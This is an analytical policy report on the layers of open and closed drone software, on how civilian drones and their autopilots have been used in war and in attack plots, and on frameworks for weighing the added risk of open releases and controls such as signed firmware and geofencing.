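# Opening Small Drones to Custom Software: Dual-Use Risk, Technical Controls and Regulation

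## What a programmable drone is, and where software can be added

A drone is a small uncrewed aircraft together with the controller and software that fly it. Regulators call this an uncrewed aircraft system (UAS). *Armed and dangerous?* (Grand-Clément, 2024), a summary of three United Nations webinars on drones, uses the term for both armed and unarmed aircraft and includes command and control equipment in the system.

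A programmable drone is one whose owner can add software, or hire someone to add it, to make the drone do things the manufacturer did not build in. A surveyor can have it photograph a quarry in overlapping strips every Monday. A power company can have it fly along a row of pylons and flag broken insulators. Some of the same abilities would also help a person who wanted to do harm. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on which software is open, because a drone has several layers of software that do different jobs.

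### One survey flight, layer by layer

Suppose an agronomist wants a photographic map of a wheat field, and her drone runs open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share. She starts by planning the flight on a laptop, using a program usually called a ground station. In QGroundControl, a free ground station, she outlines the field on a map and the program fills it with parallel flight lines. According to QGroundControl's *Survey (Plan Pattern)*, she picks a camera from a list, decides how much neighbouring photographs should overlap, and sets either the flight height or the detail she wants on the ground; the program computes the other. It treats the field as flat and level with the launch point unless she switches on terrain following. Without it, if the ground rises, the photographs overlap less than she planned, and the drone may hit something.

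The ground station sends the plan by radio to the autopilot, the software that stabilises the drone and flies it along a route. Her autopilot is ArduPilot, which is maintained by volunteers and paid developers. According to ArduPilot's *Auto Mode*, the plan is a list of navigation commands, which move the aircraft to the next point, and "do" commands, which trigger other actions, such as releasing the camera shutter. The aircraft flies straight between points and rounds off the corners, at five metres a second unless she changes the setting. While the plan runs, the autopilot ignores her stick inputs except those that turn the nose, but she can take control at any time by switching to another flight mode. If the list doesn't end with a command to land or return, the drone hovers at the last point until she takes over.

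A much faster loop runs beneath the plan and keeps the aircraft level. PX4, another open-source autopilot, divides this work among three components. An estimator uses sensor readings to estimate the drone's tilt and position. A controller compares that estimate with the intended tilt and position and computes a correction, and a mixer turns the correction into a command for each motor. PX4 reads most motion sensors a thousand times a second and passes on the results 250 times a second. All of this is firmware, which is software stored on the drone's own chips that runs when the drone is switched on. Code added here can change any part of how the aircraft flies, including its safety limits. PX4's developers designed it so that a programmer can replace any block, even while the system is running.

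A plain survey needs nothing more, but the agronomist might also want the drone to find patches of thistle and photograph them again from lower down. Interpreting images takes a lot of computing, so builders add a second computer on board, called a companion computer. PX4's *Companion Computers* describes an arrangement in which the flight controller keeps the core flight and safety code while the companion usually runs Linux, an operating system that already has plenty of vision software. The two exchange messages in a common format, MAVLink. ArduPilot's *Companion Computers* explains that the companion gets all the MAVLink data the autopilot produces and can control the autopilot in return. A programmer can therefore change where the drone goes by running a program on the companion that supplies the destinations, without changing the firmware that keeps the aircraft in the air.

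Code in the ground station can do much of this remotely because it also reads the drone's data and sends it commands, but it depends on the radio link. The last layer, internet servers, is optional on an open system. An operator with many drones might use a server to assign routes and collect pictures, but PX4 supplies no software for this, so operators have to write their own.

### Closed and open platforms

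If she does the same job with a drone from DJI, the Chinese manufacturer that dominates the civilian market, she will get her map just as well, probably with less trouble. But the two drones differ in how deep into the system outside code can reach, and in who can block that code.

DJI publishes developer kits (SDKs) that let outside programs control some functions of its drones, but it keeps control of stabilisation, battery management and the radio link. DJI's *Mobile SDK Introduction* presents this as a convenience for app developers, who then need no background in robotics. The trade news site DroneDJ reported from DJI's 2025 security white paper that start-up checks also make it impossible to load unauthorised firmware. This is DJI's own account of its product, and "impossible" may overstate the protection.

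One layer up, an app on the pilot's phone or controller can monitor the drone while a person flies it, imitate the movements of the control sticks or send a whole waypoint mission. It receives live video, along with sensor readings up to ten times a second. DJI warns that commands can take hundreds of milliseconds to arrive and may not arrive at all. To build such an app, a developer signs up with DJI and generates a key for it, which gives the company a chance to refuse.

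Third-party code can also run on the aircraft itself. DJI's *Payload SDK* lists automated flight and the analysis of video images among the things developers can build, and DJI sells an onboard computer, the Manifold 3, that runs other companies' packages for inspecting power grids, rivers and pipelines. DJI reviews such packages before mass production and before it lists them in its catalogue. According to *Lowering Barriers to Entry for Fully-Integrated Custom Payloads on a DJI Matrice* (2024), running the program on board is faster and more reliable because the task no longer depends on the controller's data link. For an older kit, DJI's *Onboard SDK Introduction* promised 200 data updates a second to code on the aircraft, compared with 10 to a phone app, and the onboard code needed no remote controller.

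According to DJI's *Product Architecture*, a drone cannot connect directly to a third-party cloud. Traffic has to pass through DJI's Pilot 2 app on the controller or through a DJI Dock, the company's ground station for unattended drones, but the server beyond that gateway can belong to anyone. DJI's *Drone Security White Paper* notes that owners can also cut the flight app off from the internet and update the drone offline. This suits customers who worry about where their data goes, but it also means that DJI cannot count on reaching a drone through its servers after the sale.

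Hardly anyone can block changes to an open autopilot. ArduPilot's maintainers can reject a change to the main version, but they cannot stop a person from making it in a private copy, because the GNU General Public License lets anyone download, build and alter the code. Some companies sell drones or flight computers with their own managed version of an open autopilot. The PX4 project lists several of these products because buyers can reinstall the standard version.

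The Linux Foundation describes Betaflight, which is also open source, as firmware for racing and freestyle flying, in which the pilot steers by hand from the drone's live video. Betaflight's *Release Notes* for December 2025 list altitude hold and position hold as new features, though ArduPilot had both long before. A drone can still be dangerous with very little autonomy. Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones now use Betaflight widely, according to Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*.

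### Three things that people call autonomy

Sellers call almost any drone "autonomous" if it can fly without someone working the controls. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026), a trade publication, warned buyers that this marketing term covers several different capabilities. Three of them are worth distinguishing.

The simplest automated function is holding position. In Loiter, a mode listed in ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, the drone keeps its height and location using satellite positioning until the pilot moves it. Betaflight's *Position Hold* says that an aircraft with false compass readings may circle or fly away at speed.

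The agronomist's drone flew over the wheat by following waypoints that a person had chosen before take-off. ArduPilot builds waypoint following on top of position hold and tells users not to try it until position hold works well.

The thistle-hunting version chooses its actions from sensor data. A program picks the next spot from the camera images, and no person approves it in advance. This can be a small engineering step up from waypoints. In ArduPilot's *Guided Mode*, the aircraft flies to a point it receives during the flight, hovers there and waits for the next. Any judgement lies in choosing the points. A person clicking on a map or a program on the companion computer can send them, and the aircraft flies the same way in either case.

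Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, draws the line differently in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). An automatic drone flies routes the operator set beforehand, and a pilot must step in when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone can fly safely without a pilot, using artificial intelligence to cope with emergencies. EASA allows automatic drones in every category of operation but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. The thistle-hunter fits neither description well, because it leaves its preset route but might be unable to cope with an emergency. EASA is concerned with drones accidentally hitting people, but the risk of misuse depends more on who or what picks the destination.

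### Dual-use, armed and armable

According to Righetti and Boulanin, the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s to emphasize that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The term now has a narrow and a broad sense. People who work on arms control and export control use it narrowly, for technology with both a civilian and a military use. In wider debates it covers anything with a good (or at least harmless) main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin use the broad sense.

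A gang that flies drugs into a prison has misused a drone in the broad sense, though no army is involved. A soldier who scouts a road with a camera drone has put it to military use, which Righetti and Boulanin are careful not to equate with misuse. Export law uses the narrow sense, while fear of a lone attacker falls under the broad one.

An armed drone carries a weapon, while an armable drone comes without one but can physically carry one. Woodhams (2018), in *Weapons of choice?*, found the terms "armable" and "weaponizable" applied to large military aircraft. Belgium and the Netherlands planned to acquire versions of the American MQ-9, and Germany had approved a €1 billion agreement to lease five Israeli Heron TPs. All of these aircraft were to be unarmed, and all three countries faced domestic opposition to armed drones. Woodhams notes that Britain and France had also acquired their drones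 unarmed and armed them later.

Some analysts don't distinguish between drones that are armed and drones that could be. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), from the London think tank IISS, applies "armed" to any uncrewed aircraft capable of carrying a munition. That definition is tolerable for a large military drone like the MQ-9. Applied to small drones, it would cover nearly every machine with spare lifting capacity, including crop sprayers and water samplers. Most working drones could be armed, so buying one is little evidence of what the buyer intends to do with it.

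### Why people want open platforms

The case for openness is strongest in research. A laboratory that studies how aircraft fly has to change the lowest layer of software, which it cannot do with a closed product. Dronecode, the foundation behind PX4, counts the GRASP Laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, which works on swarm coordination and agile flight, as part of its community. Other groups also need the same code to repeat an experiment. Righetti and Boulanin wrote in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that losing open platforms would be "devastating to the robotics field", though in the same article they called for more caution about misuse.

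Inspection mostly needs only the middle layers. Guangdong's power company built its own inspection app with the Mobile SDK, and DJI says about 5,000 drones use it. Other customers check solar panels or measure earthworks. Farmers monitor crop growth from the air, and ArduPilot has a flight mode, ZigZag, that suits crop spraying. Rescue teams search with drones, and Grand-Clément adds humanitarian work: delivering aid, helping to clear unexploded munitions, and tracking the movements of displaced people to learn where they need help. Much of this work depends on equipment that no mass manufacturer would find worth making. *Lowering Barriers to Entry* mentions gas samplers, water samplers and emergency parachutes.

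Open software also makes drones easier to repair, though this benefit gets less attention. ArduPilot runs on a wide range of circuit boards, so an owner whose board fails can fit a different one, and an owner who finds a bug can fix it. Someone who built a product on DJI's Onboard SDK depends on DJI for updates, because nobody outside the company can update the kit. DJI last released a version in February 2021, for three aircraft models.

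Righetti and Boulanin think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would do great damage, and they look instead for measures that fall between fully open and fully closed. Four such controls matter most for small drones:

- Gated access gives developer tools only to people who register, pass a check or accept conditions.
- Signed firmware makes a drone run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's valid digital signature.
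- Geofencing is software that stops a drone from entering mapped areas.
- Usage terms are contract or licence conditions on what people may use a product for.

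## How civilian drone software has been used in war and in attack plots

Whether these controls are justified depends partly on how people have already used civilian drones and how much the software contributed. The public record is long, but the events in it are evidence of very different things. The law of war may well allow a state to use civilian technology to bomb enemy aircraft in wartime, whereas a militant who flies explosives into a church commits a crime. The arrest of someone who was planning such an attack is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence that the plan would have worked. Some people arm a drone only to film it, which proves little more than that it can be done.

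Even careful lists of drone attacks mix different kinds of incident. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) wrote its *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) with Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators trace weapons in war zones. The report's table of drone "attacks" includes a Syrian militant group's attack on a church, which killed two people in 2022, and an incident in which a Japanese protester landed a drone carrying radioactive material on the roof of the prime minister's office.

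People often credit or blame software for outcomes that had other causes. A drone attack also requires an aircraft, a harmful payload and a plan for getting near the target.

### The Islamic State

*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, describes the Islamic State as the first terrorist group to use drones on a large scale. The group scouted Tabqa air base in Syria from the air before capturing it in 2014. It later used drones to direct mortar and artillery fire, drop explosives and film its attacks for propaganda.

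Kurdish fighters reported attacks by Islamic State drones from 2015. Islamic State set up its own drone unit in 2016 and greatly expanded its drone use in 2017, during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, according to *Tussen mogelijkheid en realiteit* (van ’t Land, 2026), a Leiden University study of drones in attacks and attack plots. UNOCT cites researchers who found 338 reports of Islamic State drone use in Iraq and Syria between September 2016 and February 2018, 262 of which involved offensive action.

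The group relied heavily on ordinary commercial quadcopters, so the software that helped it most was probably the software supplied with them. It kept the aircraft steady, held its position and sent back video, so that a fighter with little training could fly it. Paterson and Khalil judge that the group needed very little technical expertise to use these drones as bombers. It did need munitions, but van ’t Land points out that attackers in a war zone can usually get them.

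There is less evidence about open ground-station software. Van ’t Land lists the commercial models that armed groups and other attackers often use. Most of the familiar ones are made by DJI, but the list also includes drones from 3DR, an American company whose aircraft ran ArduPilot and worked with open ground stations. Militants could therefore get such software and use it to plan a scouting flight on a map, much as an agronomist would plan a survey. But the published totals do not separate flights by software, so we cannot tell from them how often the Islamic State used an open program, or whether it gained anything that DJI's own app did not offer.

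Many groups have since started using drones. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its assault on Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Paterson and Khalil. Some knocked out surveillance equipment, which delayed the Israeli response, and others attacked soldiers, first responders and civilians. In Pakistan, militants carried out at least 405 quadcopter attacks on security forces in 2025, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

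Worldwide totals are less reliable. UNOCT counted 65 attacks for 2020 in the Global Terrorism Database by searching for the word "drone". That search can miss attacks recorded in other words and include entries that mention a drone for some other reason.

### Betaflight and the war in Ukraine

Righetti and Boulanin reported that Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target, widely use the Betaflight firmware. It does much the same job as in a race, keeping the drone controllable at speed while the pilot chooses the target and steers towards it.

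Betaflight controls how the drone handles, but people still make the judgements. The hobby market supplied parts cheap enough that the army could afford to lose the aircraft, and the army provided the explosives and training. In *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization*, a chapter published in May 2026 by the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI, Costa adds that soldiers worked with young civilians to build drones and defences against them.

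Some of the war's biggest changes had little to do with open flight software. Jamming cut the radio link between pilots and their drones, and Russia responded with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Paterson and Khalil also describe drones that use AI to track targets, which is well beyond what racing firmware can do.

Ukraine's use of this software is hard to call misuse, because the country is defending itself against an invasion. The legality of a strike depends on whom it hits and how, not on the drone's firmware. Betaflight's developers could not easily have prevented military use, because the code is open source.

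Terrorism researchers worry more about people taking skills learned at the front elsewhere. Van 't Land describes an attack on a wealthy businessman in Russia using a drone steered by live video. He calls it the first successful drone attack on a person outside the conflict zone in Ukraine. The authorities suspect a veteran of the war. If they are right, the attacker's main advantage was probably his training, since anyone could have downloaded the software.

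Paterson and Khalil take the threat very seriously, but they accept that domestic extremists face higher hurdles than armies and will not be able to match what armies do on the battlefield. They think the war has shown that people can extensively modify commercial drones with off-the-shelf parts and open-source software.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia, one of them almost 5,000 kilometres from Kyiv. It had hidden small drones in the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried to within a few kilometres of the bases. The Russian drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying.

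Ukraine's intelligence service said that it used 117 drones in Operation Spider's Web and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Five days after the attack, independent analysts had identified only about a dozen of those aircraft. Weaver's *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Lawfare, 2025) put the confirmed minimum at twelve bombers, of two types, and one transport plane. Weaver estimated that Russia had about 100 bombers of those types before the attack, so the confirmed loss was roughly an eighth, much less than the "third" of Russia's long-range bombers in some early news reports. The loss was still serious because Russia no longer makes either type.

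The drones ran ArduPilot, which is open-source software. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* described the project's original creators as "in awe". One of them, Chris Anderson, commented on LinkedIn beneath footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy". He had helped to start ArduPilot as a hobby project, and its open licence gave him no say in how a foreign intelligence service used it.

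ArduPilot did fairly ordinary work in the attack. Judging from the released footage, Weaver thinks that it flew the drones to waypoints the planners had chosen beforehand, and that human operators took over at the last one. Chatham House adds that the autopilot kept the drones on their paths when the pilots temporarily lost the signal. This is important when the pilot is far away and the connection is unreliable. The agronomist's drone does the same if her radio link drops halfway across the wheat, provided she has set it to carry on.

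Weaver found no evidence for the stronger claim, made by some commentators, that the drones were fully autonomous, and the footage suggested that they were not. The drones took off at intervals and flew at about ten metres a second, though he thought the airframes could reach forty. Both facts are consistent with a person steering over a connection with a delay. Drones that chose their own targets would not have needed staggered launches.

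Weaver runs a company that develops cheap autonomous drones, and he expects that a future Ukrainian attack could be fully autonomous. His conclusion that this attack lacked autonomy is more persuasive because he had some interest in promoting the technology.

Chatham House mentions reports that Ukraine had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train AI for the operation. This is compatible with Weaver's account, because image recognition could have helped the drones or their pilots during part of the flight without running the whole mission. Chatham House also cautions that the full details are unknown, and video footage alone cannot show what software the drones were running.

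The planning contributed far more to the attack than the autopilot did. Ukraine's security service said that the operation took more than a year to prepare, and it had to smuggle the drones across a hostile country to within range of their targets. The attack could not have happened without the trucks that carried the drones. Ukraine could probably have replaced ArduPilot, because PX4 also flies waypoints and a state can pay engineers to write something similar.

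Bombers that carry cruise missiles are lawful military targets in wartime. But Chatham House notes that non-state groups can also get versions of all the technologies involved, and Paterson and Khalil call the operation a blueprint for attacks even outside war zones. They are right about the technology, but a small group would find it much harder to copy a year of covert work by a national intelligence service.

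### Counting plots outside war zones

Paterson and Khalil write that the number of violent plots using drones has "increased sharply over the past five years". Their evidence is a series of named cases, largely from news reports. They give no yearly totals, dataset or definition of a plot, so readers cannot check the trend from their brief. For the history of militant drone use, they draw on research such as *On the horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025), which considers how the war in Ukraine may influence terrorists.

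The brief names seven cases in Western countries since 2020:

- In 2020, far-right extremists targeted a power station in Pennsylvania using drones.
- In 2023, a British court convicted a doctoral student who had built a drone for the Islamic State.
- In 2024, US authorities arrested a teenager accused of planning to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix.
- In the same year, they arrested a man accused of plotting to destroy a power station in Nashville.
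- Also in 2024, a drone served for reconnaissance in one of the two attempts to assassinate Donald Trump.
- In October 2025, Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials.
- In November 2025, Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland, who had explosives, home-made guns and an explosive device mounted on a drone.

It is hard to identify a trend from these cases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent threat of drone enabled lone actor terrorism* reports that the British student meant to send his drone to fighters in conflict zones. His case was therefore not a plot to attack Britain, and the drone in the Trump case was for scouting.

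Paterson and Khalil also point to about 350 drone intrusions at US military installations in 2024. They acknowledge that such cases have no clear link to extremism, and the authorities could not identify the operators. They say extremists' attempts "have so far fallen short", but warn that past failures do not indicate how ambitious extremists are. In describing the seven cases, they mention explosives and 3D printing but no flight software. The Australian Federal Police, which made the Queensland arrests, funded the project behind the brief, although the two researchers take responsibility for its contents.

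Van ’t Land counted drone attacks, plans for them, and uses of drones to support an attack in the European Union, its close neighbours and the main English-speaking countries. He excluded ordinary prison smuggling, drones and parts bought in Europe for wars elsewhere, and the many sightings near airports and bases where nobody could establish the pilot's intentions.

He identified 34 incidents between 2010 and 2025 from 194 public sources, mostly news reports. Twelve were in the United States. The average was just over two a year, but 2024 and 2025 had eight each. That supports Paterson and Khalil's claim of a rise, although the numbers are so small that a few more or fewer cases would change the trend.

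Of the 34 plots, 22 were never carried out. Ten of the other twelve got as far as launching a drone, and in six of those the drone did what it was meant to do. These figures include drones meant for scouting and other support as well as for direct attacks. Wherever the authorities prevented a plot, they did so through intelligence work, and van ’t Land found no case in which a counter-drone system stopped one.

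He also found no attempt that failed because of a technical problem with the drone, which suggests that bad software did not hold these people back. But three of the four failures after launch came from pilot error, and better automation might have prevented some of them. Three cases are very few, but they are a reason to expect flight software to matter more as it improves.

Van 't Land thinks that explosives are a more important bottleneck, because Western countries regulate them and their ingredients. His data only partly support this. Investigators found explosives or their ingredients in 16 of the 25 cases where the drone was definitely meant as a weapon, so many plotters had obtained at least some of what they needed. Trying to get explosives may also have brought some of them to the attention of the police, as Van 't Land suggests when he says that controls on explosives may lengthen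 a plot and raise the chance of detection.

Public sources revealed the type of drone in only 15 of the 34 incidents. Eight involved commercial models, mostly from DJI, and five involved home-made drones. The home-made drones probably ran open firmware, since few builders write their own, but the published figures do not break the incidents down by software.

Even violent extremists still rarely choose drones. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots of all kinds in the United States in 2025. The count covers grievance-based violence as well as violence linked to extremist movements.

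Terrorists carried out 16 attacks in Europe in 2025, 12 of them with sharp objects, according to a Latvian security service assessment in bb.lv's *Latvia's Security Police Sounds Alarm* (2026). The other methods it listed were vehicles and, in one case, home-made explosives. Attacks with knives or cars take far less preparation than attacks with drones.

Van 't Land could establish the drone's purpose in 18 incidents, and in every one it was to get around the security at a guarded target. Drones may therefore be a greater danger to politicians and protected sites than the low totals suggest.

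Van 't Land's data stop at the end of 2025, and Paterson and Khalil published in March 2026, so it is unclear from either count whether the recent rise has continued.

### How armed groups get drones

The study by UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research covers the whole world and asks about acquisition as well as use. Officials from 21 countries answered its questionnaire between August 2022 and February 2023. They reported which routes armed groups had used, or had tried to use, to obtain drones:

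| Route | Countries reporting it, out of 21 |
|---|---:|
| Buying commercial drones, parts or technology | 14 |
| Smuggling across borders | 11 |
| Illicit manufacture or modification | 10 |
| Supply by a state | 8 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners | 5 |
| Capture or loss while security forces were using them | 4 |
| Other | 4 |

The average country reported 2.6 routes, and two countries with long-running terrorist activity reported all seven. Groups seem to combine routes, for example by buying parts in shops and assembling the aircraft themselves. Reconnaissance was the most common use, and armed groups had fitted weapons to drones in relatively few countries.

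The figures show how many countries had noticed a route, so a country with one incident counts as much as a country with a thousand. Participation was voluntary, the researchers did not verify the answers, and only three of the countries were European. UNOCT warns that the sample does not represent all UN members. The answers also predate much of the growth in attack drones in Ukraine.

The questionnaire had no separate option for downloading software. An official who knew of a group using a free autopilot could have recorded it under manufacture or "other", but the totals would not show this. The study is therefore good evidence that shops and smugglers matter, but it provides very little evidence about open-source code.

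During the consultations, an official from a country with long experience of drone attacks told the researchers that the country had not seen a factory-made drone for two or three years. Restrictions that DJI builds into its products have no effect on aircraft made by others, and the people who build those aircraft still need flight software.

Armed groups also learn from each other. A third of the countries had seen groups cooperate to acquire drones. UNOCT cites a statistical study by Chávez and Swed, who found that the best predictor of whether a violent group adopts drones is a link to another group that already uses them. Through such links, groups can share practical experience that doesn't come with downloaded software.

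### How know-how spreads online

People without such contacts can turn to the internet. Costa describes hobbyists who teach one another, and cites DIY Drones, an online community with more than 80,000 members. Anderson founded it, and ArduPilot grew out of it. Costa writes that many such communities promote responsible innovation but are open and hard to oversee. She also found instructions for arming consumer drones on mainstream video sites, contrary to the common belief that such material exists only on the dark web.

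Costa opens with a demonstration by an American teenager, who in 2015 posted a video of a home-made drone firing a handgun and later one of a drone roasting a turkey with a flamethrower. An online parts retailer allegedly supported the second video. A university later expelled the teenager after allegations that he had threatened to shoot people. Costa does not report any drone attack that followed, but the videos reached a large audience and showed that an amateur could arm a drone.

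Costa argues that films, games and real military footage make armed drones seem normal, and she notes that some young viewers say they would like to copy what they see. This is plausible, but her evidence consists of examples. She does not estimate how many viewers tried, and an admiring comment under a video is weak evidence that someone is planning an attack. Her examples also mostly concern arming a drone rather than programming one. Restricting flight software would not remove that material, and she instead recommends better content moderation, digital literacy teaching and ethical guidelines for maker communities.

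Van 't Land could identify how the plotters learned in 21 of his incidents. In 11 they mainly experimented for themselves, and in 8 they learned chiefly from open sources. One person asked an Islamic State drone expert for help online, and one far-right group hired a specialist.

Where van ’t Land could trace the suspects' field of work or study, most came from engineering, security or defence. The Belgian suspects of October 2025 fit this pattern. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one was a cybersecurity student and another studied defence and security. Online instructions may help most when the reader already has some technical skill, but van ’t Land considers it equally possible that unskilled plotters give up early and never appear in the data.

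Open discussion also helps the police. Many of the people in his dataset talked about their plans or shared instructions online, and he recommends that intelligence services watch these networks for early warning.

### Attempts that leave no trace

Case reports cannot show how often safeguards deter would-be attackers. If someone considers using a drone but gives up when faced with a registration form or a locked function, journalists have nothing to report. Van 't Land notes that if a counter-drone system scares an attacker away, the success is almost invisible in public sources. The same is true of gated developer tools and signed firmware, so their absence from accounts of foiled plots is weak evidence that they do nothing.

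Many failures probably also go unnoticed. A home-made drone that crashes in a field on its first test looks like any hobbyist's accident, and police sometimes keep a case quiet or release it without technical details. The authorities arrested at least one suspect in 31 of van ’t Land's 34 incidents, but the rate is high partly because of how cases enter the data. A foiled plot usually becomes public because someone has been arrested for it, and an unexplained drone over an air base isn't counted because nobody knows who was flying it.

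As a result, nobody knows how many people have attempted drone attacks, so nobody can calculate how often attempts succeed or how much any control reduces them. A low count of known cases could mean that drone attacks are difficult, that intelligence services are effective, that controls deter people, or that few extremists are interested. A rising count could come from more attempts or from closer attention by police and reporters. Access to closed police and intelligence files, which van ’t Land recommends for future research, would reveal some of the hidden cases, but not those of people who gave up before anyone noticed them.

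## How much risk an open release adds

A developer who is about to publish drone software cannot look up the odds of misuse, because nobody knows how many people have tried to attack with drones. She has to estimate the risk before the release, counting only the harm that the release would make possible. If a hostile group could soon carry out the same attack with software it already has, publishing changes little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of research on AI risks, calls this added risk "marginal risk", meaning the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The term comes from debates about AI models, but it applies just as well to an autopilot.

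### Likelihood and severity

Righetti and Boulanin adapt ordinary risk management to robotics. The developer works out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They think the possible misuses are usually easy to name, since people already know that robots can be used for military operations, terrorism, crime and surveillance, but that their likelihood is harder to estimate.

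The risk an open release adds depends partly on the nature and maturity of the work. Research on swarms, groups of robots that coordinate with one another, is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots, and finished software takes far less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. The form of release also matters. An open repository exposes all the code, a precompiled library may offer only a limited set of commands, and a journal behind a paywall reaches fewer people. Another factor is the skill needed to use the work, since even experts can struggle to reuse code that nobody has properly tested or documented. Righetti and Boulanin summarize these factors as the resources and methods a person would need to get hold of the work, change it and misuse it.

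The open autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 are mature, well documented and available for anyone to download, and each of these traits makes misuse more likely. For example, the manuals that let an agronomist plan a survey without an engineering degree also help someone who wants to misuse a drone.

To judge severity, the developer considers who or what the misuse would affect, whether it would happen once in one place or repeatedly over a wide area, and whether the harm would be direct or indirect. For example, a drone over an airport may strand thousands of passengers even if it hits nothing. For abstract research, estimates of likelihood and severity may be little better than guesses, which is one reason Righetti and Boulanin suggest involving people with other kinds of expertise.

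### Working the matrix

Righetti and Boulanin show how a developer can score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them: rating = likelihood × severity. Their example matrix looks like this:

| | Severity 1 (low) | Severity 2 (medium) | Severity 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 1 (low)** | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium |
| **Likelihood 2 (medium)** | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, High |
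| **Likelihood 3 (high)** | 3, Medium | 6, High | 9, High |

They also compare surgical-robot software with drone flight-control software, without giving numbers. They consider the drone software riskier because people are more likely to misuse it directly and a machine that can travel can do harm on a larger scale. The scores that follow are illustrative and not theirs.

Few people have access to a surgical robot, so likelihood gets a 1. Misuse could be terrible for the patient but would harm only one patient at a time, so severity gets a 2. The rating is 1 × 2 = 2, which is low. Flight-control software gets a 3 for likelihood, because armed groups already use it, and a 3 for severity, because one package can fly any number of aircraft. Its rating is 9, the highest possible.

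A reasonable person could score both differently, and some scores fall where the published matrix's table and caption disagree. Someone who considers killing a patient the most severe harm would rate the surgical software 1 × 3 = 3. That is Medium in the table, but the caption puts 1 to 3 in the low band, where the developer may not have to do anything. Someone who thinks a small drone can do only moderate damage would rate the flight software 3 × 2 = 6. That is High in the table, but the caption includes 6 in both the medium band (4 to 6) and the high band (6 to 9). The band determines whether the developer takes some measures to reduce the risk or drastic ones. Using only the table resolves both conflicts, making 1 and 2 low, 3 and 4 medium, and 6 and 9 high.

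The matrix is also too coarse to show much of a safeguard's effect. If releasing the flight software only to registered users cut the likelihood of misuse from 3 to 2, the rating would fall from 9 to 6, which is still High. The scores are only ranks, so a 6 does not mean twice the risk of a 3. The matrix is probably more useful for getting people to explain their disagreements than for measuring risk. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the weighing is partly subjective, since a company, a university and the people whom misuse might hurt will see it differently. They want developers to hear a range of views and be open about their reasons.

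The developer then has four options. She can accept the risk and publish without special measures, or avoid it by pausing the work or keeping it private. She can mitigate it, for example by leaving out problematic details, publishing a version with fewer functions, or releasing the work in stages and watching for misuse. Gated access, geofencing and usage terms are also forms of mitigation. Finally, she can transfer the risk, by which Righetti and Boulanin mean alerting colleagues, governments or other decision makers, although a warning reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it.

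Once an autopilot is public, its developers can no longer avoid the risk by withholding it. If ArduPilot's maintainers took down the project tomorrow, copies would remain. They can still decide whether to publish the next feature.

### When substitutes already exist

The matrix does not account for what else is available. Flight software that rates a 9 would get the same rating whether it was the only free autopilot in the world or the tenth. But a tenth autopilot may add almost no risk, because anyone who wants to misuse one can use any of the other nine. This argument is strong for well-equipped users such as the planners of Operation Spiderweb, who had other autopilots to choose from.

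Righetti and Boulanin's point about maturity suggests that a mature, well-documented package can take much less work to use than a clumsier substitute that does the same things. Betaflight's late addition of position hold is a small example. Other autopilots already offered the function, but workshops that built their drones around Betaflight could now use it without switching.

The effort an open release saves should matter more to a lone plotter than to a state, because a lone plotter can't pay engineers to do the work instead. Van ’t Land's cases support this only weakly.

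*International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk even if each one looks acceptable by itself. This is especially likely when developers justify a release by pointing to existing substitutes, because each release becomes another substitute that the next developer can cite.

Developers who argue that a new autopilot adds no risk because PX4 can already do the same job should apply the argument to benefits as well. If they are right, the autopilot probably adds little for farmers and researchers either. A developer who expects many people to prefer her version because it is simpler or more reliable should expect some people who intend harm to prefer it too.

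The argument that an open release adds little risk holds for near-copies of existing software, but it is much weaker for a package that makes a difficult task easy for beginners for the first time. Most releases fall between these two cases, and there is little evidence about how much risk they add. AI researchers have debated the question far more than roboticists have, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how much risk openly released AI models add compared with closed ones.

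### The case against closing everything

Righetti and Boulanin write that only a few well-resourced actors can make nuclear or biological weapons, whereas home-made robotic weapons are "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". The claim about robotic weapons seems too strong, given how many of the plots in van ’t Land's count came to nothing. But the contrast with nuclear weapons is sound, and someone could easily take it as a reason to restrict access to robotics research.

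They reject that conclusion because openness lets laboratories repeat one another's experiments, gives newcomers access to current methods and holds together an international research community. Closing research indiscriminately would sacrifice these benefits even in low-risk areas such as surgical robotics. They also worry about restrictions that look like safety measures but serve other interests. They say any system for limiting access would need clear rules so that laboratories, companies and governments could not use it as a pretext for closing their research.

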